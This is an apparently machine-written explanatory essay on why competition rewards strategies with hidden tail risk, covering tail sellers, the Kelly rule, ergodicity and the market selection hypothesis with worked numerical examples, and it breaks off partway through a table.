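# Why Competition Rewards Strategies with Hidden Tail Risk, and What This Means for Selecting AI Systems

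## What hidden tail risk is and what selecting on results means

Tail risk is the risk of a loss that is rare and very large compared with ordinary gains and losses. The name comes from the thin "tails" of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. Some businesses take on this risk for a fee, such as insurers that cover houses against hurricanes and banks that guarantee other companies' debts. In most years nearly all of the fee is profit, but in rare years they pay out many times the fee.

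Hidden tail risk is tail risk that does not show in the results or measures people use to judge a strategy. It is a problem for anyone who picks strategies, managers or products by their past results, because those that carry the risk look better than safer rivals until the loss comes. Economists have studied the problem mainly in finance, but it may also matter in artificial intelligence, where developers choose among models largely by their observed performance.

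### The tail seller's payoff

A tail seller is anyone whose strategy collects small, regular gains in exchange for bearing a rare large loss. In the options market the word "seller" is literal. Someone who sells an option that pays out only after an extreme price move collects a premium now and usually never hears of it again. In the simplest version the tail seller gains *g* in most years and loses *L* with a small yearly probability *p*, where *L* is much larger than *g*. The average yearly result is

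(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

A cautious strategy gives up some of *g* in order to avoid *L*.

The economist John Kay named this pattern the "Taleb distribution", after Nassim Taleb, who wrote *Fooled by Randomness*. *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers* (Kay, 2003) defines it as a mix of many small profits and occasional large losses. This definition includes bets that make money on average as well as bets that lose it. Other writers use the term only when the losses outweigh the gains. The two usages are easy to confuse because discussions of tail risk often combine three properties that can each occur without the others: the loss is rare, it is hidden, and it outweighs the gains.

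Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate, insures against catastrophes and discloses what one might cost it. Carrier Management's *Buffett, 87, Also Offered Few New Hints About His Succession Plans* (2018) reports that its chairman, Warren Buffett, told shareholders his experts saw about a 2 percent chance each year of a US catastrophe with insured losses of $400 billion or more. Berkshire's share might be $12 billion, far less than its other businesses earn in a year. Two percent of $12 billion is $240 million, so if the estimate is right, premiums above $240 million a year would cover this risk on average. Buffett added that no one knows the correct probability. In 2017, catastrophes ended fourteen straight years in which Berkshire's premiums had exceeded its claims and costs, according to Gallin's *No one as financially prepared as Berkshire for a $400bn mega-cat* (2018). The loss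 was rare, but Berkshire had not hidden the risk and could easily bear it.

A disclosed risk can also ruin the people who hold it. Credit Suisse's XIV notes gained value when the US stock market was calm and lost value when it was turbulent. The bank told buyers in the offering documents that the notes' long-term expected value was zero, but the notes rose for most of the period from 2010 to 2018. On February 5, 2018, they lost more than 96 percent of their value, according to *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit opinion that takes its facts from the investors' complaint. The investors allege that part of the risk stayed hidden: the bank knew that its own hedging trades would push the notes down in a turbulent market. Their law firm, Cohen Milstein, still lists the suit as open in *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG,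 et al*.

A similar fund, ProShares' *Short VIX Short-Term Futures ETF*, still trades, with half its original exposure. ProShares warns that investors could lose everything in as little as one day. The fund has gained or lost money depending on the starting date. As of August 2026, its annual return was 16.68 percent over five years, −1.29 percent over ten, and 12.60 percent since its launch in October 2011. The ten-year period includes February 2018 and leaves out the fund's first five years.

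A lottery ticket buyer has the opposite payoff from a tail seller, with a small loss nearly every time and, very rarely, a large gain. American state lotteries sold $104.7 billion of tickets in fiscal 2024 and paid $70.2 billion in prizes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sales of Lottery Tickets Nearly Doubled and Prizes More Than Doubled* (2026). Buyers as a group got back 67 cents on the dollar, so their losses outweighed their gains, even though those losses were common and visible. The states have a tail seller's payoff, with small regular receipts and an occasional enormous prize to pay, and they come out well ahead.

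A hidden loss need not be rare. Kay points to the accounting habit of labelling large losses "exceptional items" and reporting them separately from ordinary profit. A company hides frequent losses this way if it books an exceptional charge every second year but asks shareholders to judge it on ordinary profit.

The troublesome case combines all three properties. Kay's example is the Lloyd's insurance market in London, where some syndicates insured others against losses of unprecedented size. Their underwriters cited many years of collecting premiums without paying a claim. This was true, but it did not show that the premiums were high enough. Raghuram Rajan, then the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, explained in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) why such risks are so easy to conceal. A fund manager who guarantees someone's debt earns a premium without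 adding any visible ups and downs to the fund's reported returns. The manager appears to beat the competition at no extra risk until the debtor defaults.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a cautious strategy earns 4 percent every year, while a tail seller earns 8 percent in most years but has a 5 percent chance each year of losing 70 percent. If each year's result is independent of the others, the tail seller's chance of going ten years without a crash is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

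| After ten years | Share of tail sellers | Wealth per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 59.9% | $2.16 |
| One crash | 31.5% | $0.60 |
| Two or more crashes | 8.6% | $0.17 or less |

Every cautious investor holds $1.48. If a thousand of each kind start together and crashes hit each tail seller independently, tail sellers fill roughly the top 600 places in the ranking. The thousand cautious investors come next, followed by the 400 or so tail sellers who crashed. Anyone who picks from the top quarter will therefore pick a tail seller.

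The tail seller's average annual return is 4.1 percent, slightly above the cautious investor's 4 percent, but a single tail seller's wealth compounds far more slowly than that. A tail seller needs about 33 good years before a single crash to still be level with a cautious rival after it. The comparison of averages is also very sensitive to the odds of a crash. If crashes came in 5.2 percent of years instead of 5, the tail seller's average would drop below 4 percent, but the ranking after ten years would look almost the same.

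Lopsided results like these are generally misleading because most observations are better than the true average, as 95 years out of 100 are in the example. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) calculated that for one common model of extreme losses, the model behind the "80/20" rule, more than 90 percent of observations are better than the average.

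### How resources follow results

Selection on results is any process in which strategies with better observed results gain money, staff, copies or use at the expense of others. It works through three channels.

One channel is reinvested profit. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) describes an economy in which firms that realize profits survive and firms that suffer losses disappear, whatever their reasoning, so nobody has to choose the winners. This channel is slow on its own. If tail sellers and cautious investors begin with equal wealth and no crash comes, tail sellers own only 59 percent of their combined wealth after ten years.

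Outside investors make the tail sellers' share grow faster by moving money toward high returns. Rajan showed that American mutual funds with above-average returns drew substantial new money, while funds with poor returns lost much less. Suppose investors add 10 percent to each tail seller's assets every year and neither add to nor withdraw from the assets of the cautious. After ten years without a crash, the tail sellers hold 79 percent of all assets instead of 59 percent. When the crash comes, the loss falls on a much larger sum than the one that earned the early gains.

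The remaining channel is hiring, firing and copying. Someone who makes steady small gains is seen as "a safe pair of hands", in Kay's phrase, and keeps being promoted until the large loss comes. Kay also noted that no financial institution will tolerate the reverse, a trader who loses money nine days out of ten, even if the tenth day's gains cover the losses. Copying spreads a strategy without any transfer of capital. Alchian thought it was the natural response to uncertainty, because firms that cannot work out the best course can still see which firms have succeeded and do what those firms have in common. Managers who copy also avoid the blame they would get if a decision of their own went wrong.

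### Selection and incentives

None of these channels requires anyone to want the risk, or even to know that it exists. Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so before long only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If we add a washed-out bridge a few hundred miles further along, these travelers become tail sellers. They are still moving because their road has gasoline, which is unrelated to whether the bridge ahead is intact.

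Incentives work differently because people choose the risk knowingly, or at least have good reason not to ask about it. Taleb and Sandis modeled a manager who takes a share of the gains, bears none of the losses, and loses the job at the first bad result. If the amount of money under management is fixed, the manager's expected pay depends on the size of a typical gain and the number of good periods before the first loss. In the running example, the manager can expect 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, good years before the first loss. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so the manager expects the same pay whether the crash takes 70 percent of the clients' money or all of it.

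The temptation grows if a good record attracts more money. Taleb and Sandis considered a manager with a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. With fixed exposure, the manager's expected pay was about 5.5 times the pay for one good period. When exposure grew at a rate of 30 percent a period, it was about 446 times. Better contracts may not solve this, because Foster and Young (2008) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that unskilled managers can exploit any fee structure that lacks penalties for underperformance and earn at least as much in fees per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers.

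The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can leave the other unsolved. Rajan suggested that top managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they run until a year after they leave. That would make a manager who knows about the risk of a crash hesitate. It would have little effect on a manager who sincerely believes that the 8 percent a year comes from talent, and investors would keep sending that manager money.

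Taleb and Sandis reply that exposure to losses quickly deters the knowing managers and eventually removes the sincere ones by bankrupting them. This is right in principle, but in the running example the removal rate is 5 percent a year, while money and imitators can arrive much faster. Kay made a similar point about France, where road accidents reduced the number of reckless drivers, but only by 8,000 a year. Kay later added in *Tailgaters blight markets and motorways* that most tailgaters never crash, so few people learn from experience that tailgating is foolish. These are a columnist's analogies, without data on how fast real firms or traders drop out.

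### The argument in steps

The case that competition rewards hidden tail risk comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. People observe results over a window shorter than the usual wait for the loss.
2. Within that window, the strategy with the tail risk does better than the cautious one.
3. Money, jobs and imitation follow observed results.
4. Therefore the strategy with the tail risk grows at the cautious one's expense until the loss comes.

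Each premise can fail. For example, observers can lengthen the window by pooling the records of many sellers. Among a hundred tail sellers whose crashes are independent, about five crash in an average year, and the chance of a year with no crash is below 1 percent. Anyone who watches the whole group will soon see that the strategy can crash. Pooling doesn't help if the same shock hits all hundred at once, because their records then contain no more information about crashes than a single record does.

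The tail seller's lead within the window depends on the fee for taking the risk. If enough others offer the same guarantee, the fee falls, and a tail seller who earns 4 percent in good years has no lead.

Resources do not always follow results. Rajan remarked that inertia often keeps dissatisfied investors from moving their money. Some people also consider the risk itself, not just the results. According to the complaint against Credit Suisse, shareholders pressed the bank to stop selling volatility notes while the XIV was still doing well.

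The bank sold more XIV notes, raising the number outstanding from about 9 million in June 2017 to nearly 15 million on the day of the collapse. The investors allege that this made the loss worse because the bank had more notes to hedge in a thin market. The relevant futures rose by nearly 100 percent that day, while the investors say that, based on past data, the day's 4.1 percent fall in share prices should have raised them by 15 to 25 percent.

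## Average growth, growth over time and the Kelly rule

In the running example, the tail seller's average year is slightly better than the cautious investor's. But a tail seller who keeps reinvesting will almost certainly end up poorer, given enough time, because growth over time depends on a different kind of average.

### Two averages

The ensemble average is the average outcome over many parallel investors at one time. Suppose a very large number of tail sellers each start the year with one dollar. About 95 percent of them finish with $1.08 and the other 5 percent with $0.30, so the average is

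0.95 × 1.08 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.041.

The time-average growth rate is the rate at which one investor's wealth compounds over a long run of periods. Over a large number of years *T*, a single tail seller has about 0.95*T* good years and 0.05*T* crashes. Each good year multiplies wealth by 1.08 and each crash multiplies it by 0.30. Taking the natural logarithm of the whole product and dividing by *T* gives the growth rate per year:

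0.95 × ln 1.08 + 0.05 × ln 0.30 = 0.0731 − 0.0602 = 0.0129.

This is about 1.3 percent a year. On the same scale the cautious investor grows at ln 1.04, or 3.9 percent.

The gap arises because gains and losses compound. Recovering from a 70 percent loss takes a gain of 233 percent, which is nearly sixteen good years at 8 percent. The ensemble average does not reflect this because it adds up dollars across investors, so one investor's gains offset another's losses.

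A process is ergodic when its ensemble average equals its time average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes this as the exception in real-world systems. The physicist Ole Peters illustrates the difference with a coin-toss example, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats. Heads raises a player's wealth by 50 percent and tails cuts it by 40 percent, so the ensemble average is a gain of 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who stakes everything on every toss loses about 5 percent per toss in the long run.

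The tail seller's case is milder, but a century of compounding creates a large gap between the average and typical outcomes. Starting from one dollar, the average tail seller has $55.60 after 100 years and the cautious investor has $50.50. The typical tail seller, with five crashes, has $3.64. The average is high because a lucky 4 percent of tail sellers, those with at most one crash, hold 58 percent of the group's wealth. Only 12 percent of tail sellers have more than the cautious investor.

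Many textbooks estimate the growth rate by subtracting half the variance of returns from the average return. This shortcut explains why anyone who ranks gambles by their time average will seem to dislike risk, a pattern that *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) derives. The shortcut works well when returns vary by small amounts in both directions, but badly for a tail seller. With a standard deviation of about 17 percent, it gives the tail seller a growth rate of 2.7 percent, twice the true figure. An observer who has seen only good years would measure a standard deviation of zero and estimate growth at nearly 8 percent.

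### The Kelly rule

A tail seller need not bet everything. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their wealth gamblers should stake when they know the odds. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, retraces the derivation. A gambler stakes a share *f* of current wealth on a bet that returns *r* dollars per dollar staked with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. A win multiplies wealth by 1 − *f* + *fr* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

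*p* ln(1 − *f* + *fr*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best share,

*f* = (*pr* − 1) / (*r* − 1).

If a gambler calls a coin correctly 60 percent of the time and bets at even money, the formula gives a stake of 20 percent of current wealth, and wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. Staking everything would give the highest average wealth, since each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, but the gambler would have only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten bets. ERCIM News' *Optimal gambling strategies when testing by betting* recounts that Kelly also found that the best growth rate equals the relative entropy between the true odds and even odds. Relative entropy is a measure from information theory of how far apart two sets of odds are.

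Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, derive the rule for an investor who divides wealth between two assets and restores the same division every period. Their formula fits the running example directly. An investor who puts a share *f* into tail selling and the rest into the cautious strategy multiplies wealth by 1.04 + 0.04*f* in a good year and by 1.04 − 0.74*f* in a crash year. The growth rate is

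0.95 ln(1.04 + 0.04*f*) + 0.05 ln(1.04 − 0.74*f*),

and it reaches its maximum where

0.038 / (1.04 + 0.04*f*) = 0.037 / (1.04 − 0.74*f*).

The solution is *f* = 0.035, or about 3.5 percent of wealth.

| Share in tail selling | Good year | Crash year | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.0% | +4.0% | 3.922% |
| 3.5% | +4.1% | +1.4% | 3.924% |
| 7% | +4.3% | −1.2% | 3.922% |
| 25% | +5.0% | −14.5% | 3.85% |
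| 50% | +6.0% | −33.0% | 3.53% |
| 100% | +8.0% | −70.0% | 1.29% |

When tail selling makes up more than about 7 percent of the mix, the mix grows more slowly than the cautious strategy alone. Even the best mix earns only about $18 more a year on each million dollars, so an investor who avoids tail selling altogether gives up almost nothing. Good-year returns, however, keep rising all the way down the table, so anyone who judges the mixes by their good years will pick the one with the lowest long-run growth.

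The best share is also very sensitive to the odds. If crashes came in 4 percent of years instead of 5, the Kelly share for tail selling would be about 31 percent of wealth. If they came in more than about 5.1 percent of years, it would be zero. An investor who assumes 4 percent when the true rate is 5 percent will have slower wealth growth than the cautious strategy gives, and will lose 19 percent in a crash year. Tal and Tran (2020) point out in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that bettors estimate the odds from past data and often bet too much as a result. They add that the full Kelly stake can produce very large temporary losses even when the odds are right, so many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction of it.

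### Independent and common shocks

The tail sellers' combined wealth can follow either average, depending on whether they crash independently or together. Suppose a thousand tail sellers and a thousand cautious investors start with one dollar each, and crashes hit the tail sellers independently. About fifty tail sellers crash in a typical year, and the gains of the other 950 offset their losses. After ten years the tail sellers should together hold about $1,495 and the cautious investors $1,480. The tail sellers' share of all wealth rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent, although about 400 of them have crashed.

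An individual tail seller can earn the group's average return only by sharing gains and losses with others. If about fifteen tail sellers pooled their money and divided it equally every year, their wealth would grow slightly faster than the cautious investor's, and a hundred would earn almost the full 4.1 percent. Insurers rely on the same principle when they cover many houses that are unlikely to all burn down in the same year. If the tail sellers never share, fewer and fewer of them hold most of the wealth, and eventually the group of a thousand falls behind the cautious investor.

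This pooling doesn't help against a common shock. If every tail seller crashes in the same year, the group behaves like one large tail seller and its wealth follows the time average. If ten good years raise the tail sellers' share of wealth from half to 59 percent, a crash in year eleven cuts that share to 30 percent and reduces the combined wealth of both groups by 40 percent. Over the long run, the tail sellers' wealth shrinks relative to the cautious investors' by about 2.6 percent a year. These figures assume that returns stay fixed as wealth moves between the groups, whereas prices change in economists' equilibrium models of who survives.

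Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, found the same distinction in a model of natural selection. Each individual lives for one period, chooses one of two actions, has a random number of offspring, and dies. The offspring choose in the same way as their parent. Brennan and Lo call a risk systematic when it has the same effect on everyone who takes the same action, and idiosyncratic when it affects each individual separately.

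Under systematic risk, a type's numbers multiply from generation to generation like reinvested wealth. Suppose one type of individual has either 2 or 4 offspring, with equal chances, and another always has 3. Both average 3, but over one bad and one good generation the risky type multiplies by 2 × 4 = 8 and the steady type by 3 × 3 = 9. The steady type's lead grows exponentially, so that type takes over the population.

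Some risk can still help a type survive. In another of Brennan and Lo's examples, action *a* yields 3 offspring in 60 percent of generations and none in the rest, while action *b* yields 3 exactly when *a* yields none. Action *a* gives an individual more offspring on average, but a type that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *a* yields none. The type that takes over chooses at random, with a 60 percent chance of *a* and a 40 percent chance of *b*, so some of its members always reproduce.

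The formula for the winning type is the same as Lo and colleagues' formula for the investor's mix. With the running example's payoffs and crashes that hit everyone at once, the winning type would be the one whose members each sell tail risk with a probability of 3.5 percent. If crashes instead hit individuals independently, selection would favor the type with the highest average payoff, so the pure tail sellers would win. Their advantage is so small that they would need about 2,300 generations to grow from half of the population to nine-tenths. Brennan and Lo assume that the odds never change and that the population can grow without limit. They do not assume intelligence, so the survivors, like Alchian's travelers, need not understand why they survived.

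### Who is ahead in the short run

Growth rates describe the long run, but people who choose funds or managers usually decide much sooner. For the first 33 years, a tail seller is ahead of a cautious investor only if there has been no crash. The chance that the seller is ahead is 51 percent after 13 years, 49 percent after 14 and 18 percent after 33. It jumps back to 49 percent in year 34, because a seller who has had one crash has then had time to catch up. It never rises above one half again.

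Taking too much risk need not produce an early lead when the risk is less lopsided. Garivaltis (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time*, compares an investor who holds half cash and half a very volatile stock, as the Kelly rule prescribes in that case, with a rival who holds only the stock. The Kelly investor is more likely to be ahead at every date, with a probability of about 57 percent after one period, 89 percent after 50 and 96 percent after 100. The all-stock investor gains no early lead from taking too much risk because the stock's large losses are as common as its large gains, whereas the tail seller leads early because the large loss is rare.

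Even when two strategies are both sensible, the one that wins in the long run can take a long time to gain a permanent lead. Tal and Tran proved that the lead between any two essentially different strategies changes for the last time after a finite number of periods. In their simulation of the Kelly rule against a more cautious version of it, the last change came after somewhat more than 500 generations. They also showed that the strategy most likely to beat a given rival by a given date depends on both the rival and the date, and need not be the Kelly rule.

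The incentives change when investors compete for a larger share of total wealth and the size of a lead counts. Lo and colleagues modeled an investor who knows the odds and wants the highest expected share against one rival. If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the investor should do the same. If the rival takes more risk than the Kelly rule prescribes, the investor should take less risk than the rival, over any horizon. An investor who starts with more than half of the wealth may still do best by taking slightly more risk than the Kelly rule prescribes, but has no reason to take more than a reckless rival. A contest that only counts who is ahead favors the riskier strategy instead, since tail selling beats the cautious strategy in 95 years out of 100.

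### A contest over one period

Robert Bell and Thomas Cover studied a contest in which two investors each start with one unit of money and only finishing ahead of the other counts. In this basic form, the Kelly rule is easy to beat. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (Ramdas, 2026) describes how. An investor first puts the whole stake into a fair lottery that usually yields a small gain but occasionally loses everything, then invests the proceeds in the same portfolio as the Kelly investor. For example, a lottery that pays $1.053 per dollar with a probability of 95 percent, and nothing otherwise, breaks even on average. An investor who uses it finishes about 5 percent ahead of the Kelly investor 95 percent of the time and is ruined the rest of the time.

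*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 2011, reprinted from 1980) allows both players to use such lotteries. Before investing, each may make a fair randomization, exchanging the stake for any random amount that is never below zero and averages at most one unit. The best strategy is to draw an amount evenly from between 0 and 2 units and invest it by the Kelly rule. A player who does this wins at least half the time against any rival whose own draw is independent.

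To prove this, let *R* be the rival's final wealth divided by what the Kelly portfolio earns on one unit. The average of *R* cannot exceed 1. If it did, the Kelly investor could raise the expected logarithm of wealth by moving a small amount of money into the rival's portfolio, but the Kelly portfolio already maximizes it. Let the Kelly investor start with the random amount *U*. For a given *R*, the rival wins when *U* is smaller than *R*, which has probability *R*/2, or 1 if *R* is larger than 2. Averaged over all outcomes, the rival's chance of winning is at most half the average of *R*, and therefore at most one half.

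The running example shows where the tail seller's advantage goes. Without the lottery, the tail seller beats the best Kelly mix in 95 percent of years, but only by 3.7 percent. With it, this small lead decides the contest only when the Kelly player draws an amount between 1 and 1.037, which happens less than 2 percent of the time. In a good year the tail seller's chance of winning is therefore 51.9 percent. In a crash year the tail seller has only 30 percent as much as the Kelly mix earns on one unit, and wins with a probability of 14.8 percent. The overall chance is

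0.95 × 0.519 + 0.05 × 0.148 = 0.50.

Fair randomization spreads the outcomes so widely that a narrow win matters little compared with a large loss. The tail seller's frequent narrow wins therefore no longer make up for its rare large losses.

In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, Bell and Cover (1988) extended the result to contests over many periods and to other scoring rules. They concluded that there is no essential conflict between doing well in the short run and in the long run. Players do not need the lottery under some scoring rules, such as when one player pays the other according to the ratio of their final wealth. Garivaltis obtained a similar result for investors who trade continuously and care about this ratio.

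The conclusion does not apply to ordinary rankings of funds or managers, where nobody replaces the starting capital with a random amount. Ramdas calculated that one such lottery lowers the expected logarithm of wealth by 0.307, as much as a certain loss of about 26 percent would. The guarantee also fails if the rival can see the draw before choosing a strategy. Ramdas notes that Bell and Cover declined to recommend the lottery to investors. Ordinary luck may have some of the same effect, because large unrelated swings in two funds' results would make a lead of a few percent less decisive in a single year. Luck would matter less after ten good years, when the tail seller is 46 percent ahead.

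### What the time average proves

Kelly wanted a betting rule that did not depend on a gambler's tastes. In 1961 the mathematician Leo Breiman gave the rule a firmer basis with two theorems, which Garivaltis summarizes, as do Tal and Tran. The first is that, with probability one, a Kelly investor's wealth eventually exceeds that of anyone using an essentially different strategy, by a factor that keeps growing. The second is that the Kelly investor has the shortest average wait to reach a distant wealth goal.

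The economist Paul Samuelson objected that these theorems do not establish how people should invest. In standard economic theory, a utility function describes how much a person values each level of wealth, and the person chooses whatever gives the highest average utility. The Kelly rule is right for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but other people may reasonably choose differently, however long they plan to invest. In 1974, Samuelson and Robert Merton rejected the hope that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth would provide "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action".

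In the running example, someone who cares only about average wealth should put everything into tail selling, because 1.041 is more than 1.04. After a century this person will probably be poorer than the cautious investor, but may consider the small chance of a fortune worth it. A common family of utility functions describes risk aversion with a single number, which is 1 for the logarithm. Someone with a value of 2 should put about 1.8 percent of wealth into tail selling. Someone with a value of one half should put in about 6.9 percent, knowingly accepting lower long-run growth for a higher average.

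Supporters of the Kelly rule have tried to answer Samuelson with Bell and Cover's result. Samuelson worried that pairwise comparisons between portfolios may go in circles, with the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. Bell and Cover replied that two different ways of comparing portfolios both put the Kelly portfolio at the top, which they thought might meet the concern "to some extent". Stiffelman goes much further, calling the rule the objectively optimal way to invest, mainly because it is competitively optimal even over short periods. This is too strong, because the competitive result holds for players who use fair randomization or score by the ratio of their wealth. It is also no reason for someone who does not care about beating others to follow the rule. Cover was more restrained in *Universal Portfolios*, where he acknowledges Samuelson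 and Merton's "spirited defense of utility theory" and pursues a goal that depends on neither utility theory nor the Kelly rule.

Peters revived the dispute in physics journals, most prominently in a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*. Peters accuses economics of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity", because expected utility averages over parallel outcomes when each person lives through only one. Peters proposes instead that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time, an approach called "ergodicity economics".

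Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, replies that this adds little to Kelly. For an investor choosing between a stock fund and a safe asset, Toda shows that Peters's rule gives the same answer as expected utility with a risk aversion of 1. Standard theory also covers many problems that Peters's approach has no method for, such as how someone with changing income should save and invest over a lifetime. Toda concludes that the approach makes too few testable predictions to count as science. The label "pseudoscience" seems too harsh, since Toda's own stock-fund example is a prediction that researchers could test, but the complaint about the approach's narrow scope is fair.

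As of 2026, nobody seems to have replied directly to Toda's article. Researchers still use the approach, and *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* recommends the time average for gambles where the two averages differ.

Samuelson's objection is about how people should invest, and it does not change who ends up with the money. Brennan and Lo similarly call the growth-rate argument much more compelling in biology than in investing. Preferences do not change how fast an animal's offspring multiply or how fast an investor's reinvested profit grows. If the same crashes hit all tail sellers, reinvestment alone will reduce their share of wealth in the long run, even if each has good reasons for taking the risk. Money from outside investors can outweigh this effect for many years.

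## Whether markets weed out reckless investors in the long run

The growth rates in the last section are based on the assumption that returns stay the same as wealth moves between groups. In a real market, prices change as one group grows richer. These price changes could speed up the removal of reckless investors or prevent it, and economists have argued since the 1950s about which happens.

Blume and Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that Alchian's test for survival, realized profit, is weak. Firms need only do better than their actual rivals, and in Alchian's words "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that businesses that happen to maximize profits gain resources while others lose them, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had maximized profits on purpose. He also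 thought that traders with mistaken beliefs would lose their money and their influence on prices. The general claim that markets move wealth toward rational decision-makers is now called the market selection hypothesis.

### When the accurate trader wins

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) illustrate the hypothesis with a small economy. Each year, people trade two kinds of claim, one that pays a dollar if the year is calm and one that pays a dollar if there is a crash. Suppose crashes happen in 5 percent of years. An accurate trader knows this, while an optimist thinks the figure is 1 percent. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their savings between the two claims in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is.

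If each invests $100, the accurate trader puts $95 on calm and $5 on a crash, and the optimist puts $99 on calm and $1 on a crash. They split the $200 in proportion to what each put on the outcome that occurs. In a calm year the optimist ends with $102.06 and the accurate trader with $97.94. In a crash year the optimist ends with $33.33 and the accurate trader with $166.67. The optimist is a tail seller, although the two traders differ only in their beliefs about the odds.

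Each calm year multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.99/0.95, and each crash multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. Over a long run of years, the logarithm of this ratio falls by an average of

0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.041

a year. This is the relative entropy between the true odds and the optimist's odds, the same measure that appears in Kelly's work. It is zero only for someone whose odds are exactly right, so the optimist's share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing. Errors on the cautious side cost wealth too. Someone who thinks crashes come in 14 percent of years loses ground about as fast as the optimist does.

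If no trader has the right odds, the one who comes closest eventually ends up with the money. For example, one trader might believe the crash rate is 1 percent and everyone else 2 percent, when the true rate is higher than both. The traders who believe 2 percent end up with the money, and crash protection stays too cheap forever because its price reflects their beliefs.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) proved much more general versions of this result, in which traders may have any of the usual attitudes to risk and the odds may change over time. The main conditions are that all traders are equally patient, that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible outcome.

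Complete markets matter because they let people bet on their disagreements. Blume and Easley explain this by looking at whole futures instead of single years. The optimist is sure that, over an unlimited future, crashes will come in 1 percent of years, and regards any future with more crashes as impossible. The optimist therefore sells all income in those futures to the accurate trader in exchange for more income in the others. Crashes actually come in more than 1 percent of years, so the accrued income in the future that happens belongs to the accurate trader.

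### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The last section showed that an investor who takes more or less risk than the Kelly rule prescribes falls behind one who follows it. Blume and Easley found something similar in 1992, in a model where each trader follows a fixed rule for saving and investing. In that model, a perfectly rational investor whose preferences lead them to depart from the Kelly rule could lose everything to other traders. The later theorems, which let traders choose how much to save, contain no such result.

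The reason lies in how people trade when markets are complete. They exchange claims until no further exchange can benefit both sides. For any two traders *i* and *j*, this means that after *t* years

(marginal utility of *i*) / (marginal utility of *j*) = constant × (patience of *j* / patience of *i*)^*t* × (probability *j* gave to events so far / probability *i* gave to them).

Marginal utility is the value of one more dollar of spending, and it becomes very large only when spending is close to zero. Patience is the value a person puts today on a unit of satisfaction next year. If *i* has worse beliefs than *j* and the two are equally patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. Total resources are limited, so *j*'s marginal utility cannot fall to zero. *i*'s marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means *i*'s spending must shrink toward zero.

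A trader's attitude to risk affects only how quickly their spending shrinks as their marginal utility grows. In the simplest case, where total resources never vary, traders with accurate beliefs will insure themselves fully once prices reflect the true odds, whether they are bold or timid, because bearing risk then earns nothing extra.

This reasoning depends on limited resources. If the economy grows, Blume and Easley add a term to the survival condition that depends on the growth rate and the shape of each trader's utility function. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the optimist has a risk aversion of 1 and the accurate trader has a risk aversion of 4. The optimist's handicap is still 0.041 a year, but the accurate trader's is now 0.06, so the optimist ends up with nearly everything. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen without any uncertainty. The risk aversion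 number also measures how strongly a trader prefers to spend evenly over time, and a trader with a higher number has less reason to save when they expect to be richer later.

Differences in patience can have the same effect. The optimist would outlast the accurate trader if the optimist valued next year's satisfaction 99% as much as this year's and the accurate trader valued it 94% as much.

### Missing markets

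An accurate trader cannot profit from a rival's mistake without some way to bet against it. Blume and Easley constructed an example with a single asset that doubles in value each period. An accurate buyer knows this, but an optimistic buyer expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, which is enough to reduce the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth from one half to below 2 percent within ten periods. If the two could also bet directly on the asset's return, the optimist's share would fall toward zero instead.

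The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley say, but real markets also lack some bets. Someone who suspects that a hedge fund is hiding tail risk can decline to invest in it, but usually can't sell its shares short. Blume and Easley also report a somewhat reassuring result of Sandroni's, that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets. The buyer in the example who had accurate beliefs but saved too little had a different utility function.

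### How long selection takes

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), by the economist Hongjun Yan, examines a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones disappear in the long run, but with realistic numbers this is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with large and lasting errors can come to dominate.

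The two-claim economy shows roughly how long this takes. In the table, the true probability of a crash is 5 percent a year, and each optimist starts with the same wealth as an accurate trader.

| Crash rate the optimist believes in | Change relative to rival in a calm year | Change relative to rival in a crash year | Typical years to fall from half to a tenth of their combined wealth | Chance of being ahead after 100 years |
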